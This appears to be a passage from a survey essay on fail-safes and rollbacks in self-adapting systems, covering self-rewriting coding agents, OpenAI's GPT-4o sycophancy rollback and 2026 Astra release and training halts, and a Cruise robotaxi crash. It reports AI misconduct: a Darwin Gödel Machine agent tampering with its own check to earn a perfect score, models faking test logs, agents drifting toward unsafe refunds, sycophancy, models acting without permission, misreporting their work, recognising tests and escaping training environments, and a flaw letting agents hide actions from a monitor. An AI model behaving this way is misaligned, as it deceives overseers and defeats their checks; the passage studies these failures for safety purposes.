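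More demanding tests don't make up for a missing hard goal. If the only hard goal covers mean packet loss, no test will fail because one laboratory has lost its connection to the network. The framework does let people add a rule later that every mote must be able to deliver packets, and apply it to existing scenarios.

Gabor and colleagues want the system to have less freedom to change once it is in use, which they call a cool-down. It should be allowed to change less at the customer's site than during development, and less at runtime than during installation. If it appears to need a more drastic change, a person should normally step in first. These limits make it harder for automatic adaptation to undo decisions that the developers had good reasons for.

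Small changes can still add up. Suppose the cool-down lets a mote shift at most 20% of its messages from one link to the other per cycle. The mote could still go from 0/100 to 100/0 in five permitted steps, over 50 minutes, without alerting anyone. Mahdavi Hezavehi (2025), in *Methodological Considerations for Self-adaptive Systems*, warns of a related problem, in which adaptations that each serve one goal slightly harm others until the system has drifted away from its intended purpose. Engineers could address this by also limiting how far the configuration can move from the last one a person approved.

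The size of a change is also a poor measure of its danger. Moving a few messages to an unreliable link could cut off access control for a laboratory, while a complete rerouting might be harmless. A second essay by the same author, *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems* (Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025), finds that self-adaptive systems usually choose changes by expected benefit, sometimes by cost, and rarely by risk, and argues that they should also estimate risk at runtime. A cool-down that called a person for risky changes as well as large ones would seem more useful, but its risk estimates would be unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, where people need them most.

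The cool-down may also restrict the network most when it most needs to change, because an older system has had more time to meet conditions its developers didn't expect. How much freedom to leave the network is a practical question, but Gabor and colleagues present a formal framework, with no experiment that could help answer that question. They say the feasibility of running development this way has yet to be proved.

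### Leaving the operating domain

Updating a model or ranking helps only if some available configuration is good enough. Weyns and Andersson consider what to do when no configuration is good enough because conditions or requirements have moved outside the system's operating domain. Their simplified sensor network can carry up to 30 packets per second when interference is low and 10 when it is high. If its owners want 40, no power setting can reach that rate, and the system itself has to change.

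In the proposed design, a system that detects an unforeseen circumstance outside its operating domain first goes to a safe state. It then searches a catalogue of software components, each with a data sheet listing what it can do and under which conditions. For the sensor network, it might find a module that lets the motes switch between two radio frequencies. The system tests the module in a sandbox, an isolated copy where mistakes do no harm, and installs it if the evidence is good enough. People can set new goals, comment on what the system has detected and advise on the change.

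Weyns and Andersson call this architecture exploratory and partly speculative, and they report no implementation. In their worked example, the owners request the higher throughput, so the system doesn't have to discover the new condition or infer what people want. Discovering the condition is harder, because the system must recognise that it has left its operating domain before it can go to a safe state. Weyns and Andersson note that in many practical systems nobody knows exactly where the boundary of that domain is. The data sheets have the same weakness, since they cover only the kinds of interference that the radio module's manufacturer considered.

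## Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Coding agents already rewrite their own software, whereas Weyns and Andersson's design for a sensor network that installs its own new software has not been built. A coding agent consists of a language model and a program around it, often called a harness, that gives the model instructions, lets it read files and run commands, and determines what happens after each step. The harness is ordinary code, so an agent that can edit code can edit its own harness.

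### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Nobody can produce such proofs for a practical agent, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing. Their Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) repeats four steps:

1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents, which at first contains only one. A high score raises an agent's chance of selection and a large number of offspring lowers it, but the chance is never zero.
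2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code, which creates a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts ten coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On the main benchmark, the strongest agents go on to 200.
4. Every new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The language model stays the same throughout. The rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive also stay the same, because the agents can't edit that code.

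The first agent solved 20.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned, for example, to replace a single passage instead of overwriting a whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents, so a system that kept only improvements would have discarded that line of agents.

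These results are from 2025, and scores are now much higher. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), the starting agent already solved 60.0% of 60 tasks from another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and a rerun of the DGM raised this to 86.7%. The paper's own method produced an agent that solved 73.3% of SWE-bench Verified without having trained on it. Better language models probably account for much of the improvement since 2025.

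### A perfect score without a fix

Language models sometimes claim to have used a tool when they haven't. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which worked on the project, describes a model that wrote a log showing that its code had passed software tests, though it had never run them. The log then became part of the model's input, and the model treated it as evidence that its code worked.

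Zhang and colleagues set the DGM to fix this. They replaced the coding score with one from 0 to 2, averaged over three tasks. An agent earned up to one point for avoiding false claims and, once it made none, up to one more for using its tools throughout. In 150 rounds, one agent reached 1.67 through real improvements. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, without fixing the behaviour. Against explicit instructions, it had altered some of its own code that the check relied on, so the check no longer detected the false claims.

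This kind of cheating occurred even though the researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents. They report that it was more frequent when the code wasn't hidden, so hiding it evidently helped.

All of this happened in a sandbox with strict time limits and little access to the web. The isolation limited any damage but couldn't reveal that the score was false. People had to discover that by reading the archive, which records every change from parent to offspring. Sakana AI credits this record with the quick discovery.

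If the researchers had kept only the scores, they would have wrongly concluded that the agent scoring 2.0 had solved the problem and that the one that legitimately scored 1.67 was second best. The DGM would also have kept favouring the 2.0 agent as a parent, since it selects partly by score. The evidence was unusually easy to interpret because the agent's ancestry contained only two changes, but Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make agents too complex for people to understand.

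### Drift through model, memory, tools and workflow

The DGM changed its agents in an experiment, and nobody deployed them, but other agents change while they are in use. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which alters its own tools while it works on a programming problem. An agent may also change without editing any code, by saving notes about what worked.

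In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested four ways an agent can change: through its model, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps it follows). They call unintended, harmful change of this kind misevolution.

To study changes to the model itself, Shao and colleagues examined Absolute Zero, a method in which a language model invents coding problems and trains itself to solve them. Every model they tested gave fewer safe answers to harmful requests after this training, even though the problems contained nothing harmful. A model trained by imitation on the same kind of solved problems gave safe answers 52.25% of the time, compared with 63.5% after the original trial-and-error training. Shao and colleagues suspect that the pressure to optimise for the task causes the decline in safety, but they call this comparison preliminary.

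The main memory experiment used SE-Agent, which writes down strategies from past coding tasks and consults them later. After three rounds it refused far fewer requests for malicious code, even though its underlying model had not changed. A second experiment gave agents records of past cases and their ratings. For example, a customer asks about the exchange policy, and the agent pays out a refund nobody requested because its records show that refunds earn high ratings. In one run of 40 such cases, the number of unsafe responses ranged from 14 for GPT-5 to 39 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with none without memory. The researchers had written the records to make the bad shortcut look successful, so the result shows how easily a biased memory misleads a model, but not how often memories become biased.

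The researchers tested tool use with 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent could build a tool, and in the second it could reuse that tool where security mattered. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely. In a separate example, an agent built a tool for removing personal details from customer data and reused it on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients. Agents were even worse at vetting other people's tools. Given 371 software projects with hidden malicious code, the best model refused only 7.28% of them.

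For workflow, the team used AFlow, which rearranges an agent's steps to raise its coding score. The winning arrangement made three attempts and chose among them. This looked harmless, but when the request was harmful, the choosing step tended to select the most detailed answer, which could also be the most dangerous.

The table compares the memory and workflow agents before and after they changed, and shows the effect of adding a safety instruction:

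| What changed | Coding tasks solved | Malicious requests refused | Refused with added instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | 46.0% → 60.0% | 99.4% → 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | 81.6% → 93.3% | 36.3% → 5.6% | 13.1% |

Both agents had improved on the objective they were optimised for. The added instructions told the memory agent to treat its notes as reference material and make its own decision, and told the workflow's selection step to avoid harmful answers. Each instruction recovered only about a quarter of the lost refusals. Someone also had to find the problematic workflow step, which the optimisation had introduced, before adding the instruction.

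Extra safety training for one self-trained model raised its rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%. Asking agents to assess outside tools before adopting them worked much better. The best model's refusal rate for malicious projects rose from 7.28% to 69.0%, though it would still have accepted nearly a third of them.

### Why an earlier pass may no longer count

A check before deployment tests one combination of model, memory, tools and workflow. Once the agent saves a new memory or tool, it is running a combination that nobody has tested.

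Shao and colleagues tested a simulated customer-service agent every ten rounds for 100 rounds. The first five tests, through round 50, showed stable behaviour and no sign that it would collapse by round 60. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted one unreasonable refund and received a high rating.

Checking each change as it happens would help, but a change can be safe in one place and unsafe in another, as with the tool for removing personal details. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) therefore recommends one check when the agent changes and another when it reuses what it has saved. Shao and colleagues propose the same for tools, but they didn't test it.

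A test result can also stop being valid when the agent's surroundings change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, had language models rewrite small programs to make them more efficient. The programs had to check permissions before acting. One learned optimisation was to store the result of a permission check and repeat the check only when a local version number changed. This was more efficient and passed every test. The researchers then made permission also depend on a grant from elsewhere, which could be withdrawn without changing the local version number. After this change, 22 of the 24 programs optimised by GPT-5.6 Sol acted without permission. The original programs remained correct because they checked every time.

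The team repeated this with the DGM's own code for scoring and selecting agents, combined with parts of a similar system. In 22 of 48 runs, the system kept selecting an unsafe program because it had scored highly before the rule changed, even though the archive already contained a correct program. After the researchers refreshed the scores, all 48 runs selected programs that passed the updated tests, although three were still unsafe on separate tests with new combinations of events.

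Detecting the failure didn't always stop it either. In another experiment, the system started from 42 failed programs and considered two proposed replacements for each. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor, the current program and both replacements failed the tests in six cases. A rule that then kept the current program left all six unsafe programs running, while a rule that restored the original made all six safe.

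An older version is only a good fallback if it passes the current tests, so Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a rollback that first rechecks earlier versions and pauses the program if none passes. In their core study, which followed programs through 12 rounds of edits, every program under this rule ended up correct. These programs cost on average over 43% less to run than the originals, excluding the cost of the tests. The researchers started with programs they knew to be correct and a complete statement of what each was allowed to do, but few people who deploy an agent have either.

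### Small losses that regression tests miss

A regression test checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. *HarnessX* (2026) describes a system that edits an agent's harness and rejects any edit that makes a previously solved task fail. Each task gets two attempts and, by the usual convention, counts as solved if either succeeds. If the chance of success on one attempt is p, the chance of passing is

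1 − (1 − p)²

An edit that lowers p from 0.9 to 0.7 reduces the chance of passing only from 99% to 91%. The test will usually not detect the loss, and the next edit can make it larger.

Something similar happened in a simulated telecoms service, where the system kept adding reminders to the agent's instructions. Success rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as the reminders began to conflict. A model reviewing the edits identified them as all of the same kind but approved another, and success fell to 80.7%. The system recovered two rounds later by replacing the reminders. On a more varied set of tasks, success with a single harness peaked at 73.8% and ended at 49.5%. Keeping several versions of the harness for different kinds of task prevented the decline, and success ended at 87.4%. *Self-Healing Harness* had found the same weakness in checking new rules one at a time.

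*HarnessX* also reports an edit that raised success from 74.8% to 79.6%, mostly by improving the agent's searches. But some of the newly solved tasks passed only because the agent's answers exploited regularities in the scorer. The regression test did not flag the edit because nothing had got worse. In the next round, the system analysed records of how the agent had reached its answers, found the problem and restricted the new tool.

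Stricter safeguards also block good changes. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), safeguards cut the rate of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the rate of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%. The checks used to select updates agreed with results on new tasks only about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing if the question is simply whether an update helps.

### Keeping the test separate from the search

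Part of the trouble is that the same tests are often used both to choose the best variant of an agent and to measure it. Suppose 80 variants are equally good, and each solves half of all tasks in the long run. On a test of 50 tasks, their scores will vary by about 7 percentage points (one standard deviation) through luck alone, and the best of the 80 will score about 67% on average. On 50 new tasks, that variant will most likely score about 50%. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore requires the final check to use different data from those used to select a change.

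The DGM's gains carried over to Polyglot, a benchmark its search had never used. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice the first agent's 14.2%. The gains reported for HarnessX are harder to interpret because its developers measured them on the same tasks that guided the edits and chose the best round.

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) separates the two more strictly. A separate scorer tests each saved version on held-out data only after the run has ended, so it can't influence which changes the agent keeps, and the agent can't learn to exploit it. Automatic checks also search the starting files for leaked answers.

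*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* removes task scores from the search. Its method proposes several changes based on the agent's own code, combines them, and accepts the result if it passes fixed checks on its structure and operation. It reached 85.6% on SWE-bench Pro, almost as high as the DGM, in about a ninth of the time. Because scores play no part in selection, an agent has much less opportunity to game them. However, checking that a program is well formed and runs wouldn't detect a drop in refusals, so this method still needs a separate safety test.

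### Safeguards that the agent can edit

An agent that edits its own harness can weaken the safeguards inside it, even by accident. *Ouroboros* (2026), which describes a coding agent that changes its own core, treats prompts, tests, review rules and recovery procedures as vulnerable to self-modification. Some of the agent's other safeguards are independent of it, including an external spending limit and a separate channel for the operator. The agent once deleted nearly all of its unsaved work, and an existing rescue mechanism responded before the operator reset it.

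Instructions are the weakest safeguard of this sort. They reduced misevolution in Shao and colleagues' tests, but the DGM agent with the perfect score had disregarded an instruction. Its sandbox, its time limits and the archive rules applied whether or not it followed instructions.

The DGM's scoring code was also out of the agent's reach, but the agent still defeated it because the check relied on output from the agent's own code. Both the scorer and the evidence it uses have to be independent of the agent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues met this condition by recording each program's effects separately, so a program couldn't pass just by reporting good behaviour. They also scored each program on whether it completed the work it was allowed to do, so it couldn't pass by refusing everything.

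Some newer systems, including Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also change the procedure by which they modify themselves, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). Zhang and colleagues leave editable archive and selection rules for the DGM to future work, but they also suggest giving such a system a part that it can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. Adding that part seems more urgent, because if an agent could edit the archive, its developers might lose the record that exposed the false score.

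HarnessX can require human approval for risky edits, but its developers didn't use this in their automated experiments, so their results don't show how many bad edits a reviewer would catch. Approval matters most for actions that the agent can't undo. Restoring a customer-service agent's memory from last week would stop it from paying more needless refunds, but it wouldn't recover the money already paid. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends authorisation and spending limits for consequential actions, with controls independent of the agent's learning.

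## Withdrawing an update or halting training at OpenAI

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, software decided which rewritten agents to keep. At OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, staff train and test each new version of a model, then decide whether to release it. In April 2025 they released an updated version of GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that had learned to please its users too much, and withdrew it within days.

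GPT-4o was not a self-adaptive system, because it did not adapt by itself at runtime. The process for updating it resembled one, though, in that users rated answers, OpenAI trained on the ratings, and the new version went back to the users after people decided to release it. Someone at OpenAI also had to trigger the fail-safe by ordering the rollback, whereas Google's cooling system can switch to its fallback automatically.

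### How GPT-4o became too agreeable

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of the company's two accounts, describes reinforcement learning with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

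User ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is right. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with the chatbot develop over time. Both accounts appeared within about a week of the update's release, so their explanation of the cause is provisional.

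### The decision to release

Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. The A/B test also looked good. In it, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. The safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.

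None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time, its written rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. That research was not yet part of the release process.

Expert testers also talked to the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good metrics more weight than these vague concerns and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

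The mistake is easier to see in hindsight. Experienced testers probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out well, and a company that stopped every time they did would release very little. Still, the unease could have prompted OpenAI to look for something its tests didn't measure. It could have spent a few days asking the testers for examples and turning them into a test, which would have been much less disruptive than a public rollback.

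The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night, to reduce the harm quickly, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because staff wanted to avoid causing new faults.

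### Objectives that leave out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when an objective covers only some of the things people care about. In its model, the state of the world has L attributes, s₁ to s_L, and people's true utility, U(s), increases with each. Resources are limited by a constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, so at the limit, increasing one attribute requires decreasing another. The optimiser's objective depends on only J < L of the attributes, and the optimiser keeps improving that objective for as long as it runs.

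Their example is a system that recommends content. People value four things equally: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The four squares may add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose the system starts with 1 for each of these and 7 for each of the other two:

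| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The objective and true utility rise together at first, so anyone who checks early finds that the system works. After the halfway point, true utility falls while the objective keeps rising. The last step improves the objective by 1% but lowers true utility by about 12%.

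Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under two conditions, full optimisation can push true utility below any level u, whichever attributes the objective includes. The first is that, for every u, the set of possible states worth at least u is compact. Roughly, this means that a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or worth less than u. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough before it reaches its minimum. In the example above, the loss stops when diversity and well-being reach zero, but it would continue if they could keep falling and release more resources for revenue.

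The first condition holds when, for instance, each attribute has diminishing returns. The paper measures returns by an attribute's sensitivity:

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

This is roughly the extra utility people get for each extra unit of resources spent on attribute i. It must never increase as the attribute grows, and must tend to zero. Utility and resource use must each be a sum of separate terms, one per attribute, and a unit of any attribute must require at least some minimum amount of resources. These assumptions are fairly ordinary, which makes the result more worrying.

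When a user was mistaken, GPT-4o could not both agree with the mistake and correct it in the same reply, so gaining approval by agreeing made the model less honest.

The theory doesn't fit the training perfectly. OpenAI's reward included a signal that discouraged sycophancy, so it didn't omit honesty altogether, but the new signals outweighed that one. Training also stopped after a finite time, whereas the theorem describes endless optimisation and can't predict when an update will turn bad. The theory fits the release checks better, because they left out sycophancy entirely.

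### A fail-safe with the same omission

Suppose users ask a chatbot 100 questions. In 80 of them, a good answer is also a welcome one. In the other 20, the user is wrong about something and won't enjoy hearing it. The earlier version corrects these users and the update agrees with them:

| | Earlier version | Update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thumbs-up for the 80 ordinary answers | 72 | 72 |
| Thumbs-up for the 20 answers to mistaken users | 6 | 18 |
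| Approval | 78% | 90% |
| Mistaken users corrected | 20 | 0 |

The engineers add a fail-safe that withdraws any version whose approval drops below 75%. The earlier version had 78% approval, and the update has 90%. The undesired optimisation has raised approval, so the fail-safe is less likely to withdraw the update than the earlier version, even though the update is the one people need it to catch.

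A release gate that relies on approval would also reject a repair. If the engineers later train a version that corrects mistaken users again, its approval is 78%, 12 points below the current version's in a trial.

A separate test would help, but changing the limit from 75% to another figure would not. One such test asks the model questions that contain a known mistake and counts how many it corrects. The update scores 0 out of 20 on that test.

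OpenAI's real checks also overlapped with its training objective, though less completely. The A/B test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and training had used the same kind of ratings as a reward. After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. The second change is probably more valuable, because a sycophancy test covers only the gap in testing that OpenAI now knows about.

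### Changing the objective in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell derive two main remedies. One is to forbid the optimiser to change any attribute that the objective omits. If diversity and well-being stay at their starting values, every gain in a suitable objective is also a gain in true utility. But engineers would have to protect many attributes that they have not listed and may not know about.

The other remedy is for people to check the result regularly and keep the objective, replace it or switch the optimiser off. This alone guarantees little because, in the worst case, the optimiser destroys much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the objective before anyone can react, and the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. The paper therefore assumes an efficient optimiser, which lowers omitted attributes only as far as the objective requires.

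People can then guarantee an improvement by including the attributes with the highest sensitivity and updating the list as conditions change. In the recommender example, an attribute's sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to begin with revenue and engagement. Halfway through, all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the designers should stop. After that, diversity and well-being have the higher sensitivity and belong in the objective instead.

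Combining the two remedies works better still. If the objective at each step contains the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the optimiser leaves the others unchanged, the process converges on the best possible state. For this to work, people must know how much they value each attribute at each moment, including those that nobody measures, and the optimiser must change the world slowly enough for them to respond. OpenAI's update reached all its users in about a day, and its staff needed two more days to see that something was wrong.

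### GPT-6.1 Astra, held back before release

In late September 2026, seventeen months after the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model, after internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the company did so because the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave false accounts of what it had and had not done.

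As with GPT-4o, the model had improved in other ways. It wrote better and handled long tasks with less help, according to InfoCity's Russian-language report *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026). Jain said it was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Mint describes a choice between a more persistent model and one that avoids unsafe or unauthorised actions. Training for persistence may have caused the other problems, but OpenAI has not established this. InfoCity reports that the company plans to study the causes and use the model's base for further training.

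The gate worked this time because OpenAI had tests for the property that had worsened. In 2025 it had no release test for sycophancy and used deception results mostly to track progress. The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is consistent with the changes OpenAI promised after the rollback, although public attention on the company in September 2026 may have influenced it just as much.

A release gate also does not restrict use inside the company. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants development to be safe everywhere but sets "an extremely high bar" for what it ships to users.

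Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed about as well as the already released GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor reporting had been one of the reasons for holding back GPT-6.1, so OpenAI evidently tolerates some decline in this area when it decides whether to release a model.

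The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. If a model behaves better in tests than in use, it can pass a gate that should have stopped it, however well the tests cover what people value.

### Halting training in August and September 2026

OpenAI also halted training twice in 2026, after its models got past the limits on their environments during training or testing and reached outside systems.

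OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first on 18 August. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Its second stated reason was early evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's own risk framework. It wanted to use smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment before going ahead with the large run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the large run restarted on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place.

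The new requirements included stronger isolation from the internet and a monitor that examines the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. If staff couldn't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they were expected to pause the run. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

In September the monitor detected another breach within 15 minutes, faster than its target, but according to Mint the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. That was far longer than the half hour the August procedure allowed for ruling out a false alarm. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

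OpenAI was to resume training only once it was confident it had fixed the problem, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October. Before then, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI cut off internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

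That exercise is better evidence than a list of new rules would have been, but OpenAI both set the condition and judged whether it had met it. In October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

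A training halt is weaker than a rollback in that whatever the model has already learned remains in it until engineers train it further or go back to an earlier saved copy. A halt still prevents the model from learning anything worse and gives engineers time to repair its surroundings. Similarly, when people switch off the optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the state stops changing but doesn't return to what it was.

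### What a rollback needs

A rollback needs a sound earlier version. Millions of people had already used OpenAI's earlier version, which is better evidence of soundness than any test. It was better than the update but not necessarily free of sycophancy, since staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o before the April update. Rolling back also removed any parts of the update that worked, because OpenAI had combined many changes into one release.

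The earlier version may also be flawed if the behaviour changed gradually. Suppose the chatbot in the example at first corrected all 20 mistaken users, then corrected 5 fewer after each of four updates. If the engineers noticed only after the fourth update and went back one version, the chatbot would correct just 5 of the 20. They would need to go back four versions, and they would know this only if they had a record of corrections from before the first update.

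Detection must also be quick. OpenAI took only about two days after the full release to detect the problem, partly because the change was large and appeared in ordinary conversations. A model that made people slightly more dependent on it each month would be much harder to detect. Releasing the update to 1% of users first would have limited the harm, but it might also have delayed detection, because fewer people would have complained. OpenAI's small trial had shown only that users liked the update.

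The hardest requirement to meet is that people can undo the effects. OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the update as endorsing harmful ideas. Restoring the old model did not undo anything people had already done on such advice. A release gate is therefore more useful than a rollback wherever a model can do lasting harm, even though it relies on less evidence.

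Restoring the old model also leaves in place the thumbs-up ratings that users gave to flattering answers in those few days. Unless someone removes these ratings from the training data, they could make a later version more flattering too.

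## Driverless cars whose fallback was wrong for the situation

When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, people decided when to act and which version to restore. A driverless car has to choose its own fallback, sometimes within a fraction of a second, from a list that engineers wrote in advance. In San Francisco, such fallbacks went wrong for one Cruise taxi in October 2023 and for many Waymo taxis in December 2025.

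Engineers at both companies changed the software and sent updates to the fleet, and the cars did not learn on the road. These cases therefore involve no learned optimisation, and show only whether a preset fail-safe response stays safe in unforeseen circumstances.

### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless car breaks down, it should reach a resting state that engineers call a minimal risk condition. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) quotes the definition from J3016, a standard vocabulary for automated driving from the engineering body SAE. The definition describes a "stable stopped" condition meant "to reduce the risk of crash". As Koopman points out, this need not be the least risky option, and the standard does not claim to cover safety.

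Whether a stop is safe depends on what is around the car. On a fast road, a car with a failing sensor is usually safer at the roadside than in its lane. If a fire engine is waiting behind it, stopping in the lane protects the passengers but delays help for someone else. If a person is lying under the car, pulling over is more dangerous than staying still because it could drag them.

Cruise ranked its cars' malfunctions in five levels, only by how well the car could still drive. At the third level the car pulled over, at the fourth it slowed gradually while steering away from places such as junctions, and at the fifth it stopped in its lane. Separate rules for collisions took some account of what the car had hit, and those rules failed in October 2023.

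### The collision on 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for paid passenger services. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and many passages in the public version of its report are blacked out. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm represented both Cruise and General Motors. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

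At about 9:29 pm, a Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both drove towards a crossing on the far side of the junction. A pedestrian had stepped onto it against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car.

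The Cruise car's software had tracked the pedestrian correctly for more than half a minute. Its predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision between them, but the software checked only whether either would cross the Cruise car's own path. After the Nissan hit her, the software intermittently lost track of her. It detected something unidentified on the road ahead and began to brake in response, a quarter of a second before the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

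She had landed in the lane 0.78 seconds before the car reached her. Exponent calculates that braking at that moment would have narrowly avoided contact, and that a human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that the industry promises reactions much faster than a human's. He also thinks a collision in the next lane should have been enough of a warning.

The first impact may therefore have been hard to avoid, but the car then made the injuries worse. It ran over the pedestrian, stopped for about a twentieth of a second, and began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

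### Why the car moved again

After a collision, the car could make either an emergency stop, staying where it was, or an "outermost lane stop", moving out of traffic. The software chose between them based partly on the kind of object involved and which side of the car the object had hit. It treated every object other than a motor vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so its failure to recognise the woman as a person did not affect the choice.

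The car's response depended on the side of impact, which the software determined from the object's last tracked position. At that point, the pedestrian was so close to the car that its lidars, which measure distance with lasers, could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over.

The car was already in the outermost lane, so even this manoeuvre did not require it to move. However, its map had the wrong label for the edge of the lane, so the software searched for another place to stop. With a correct label, the car would probably have stayed still despite the first mistake.

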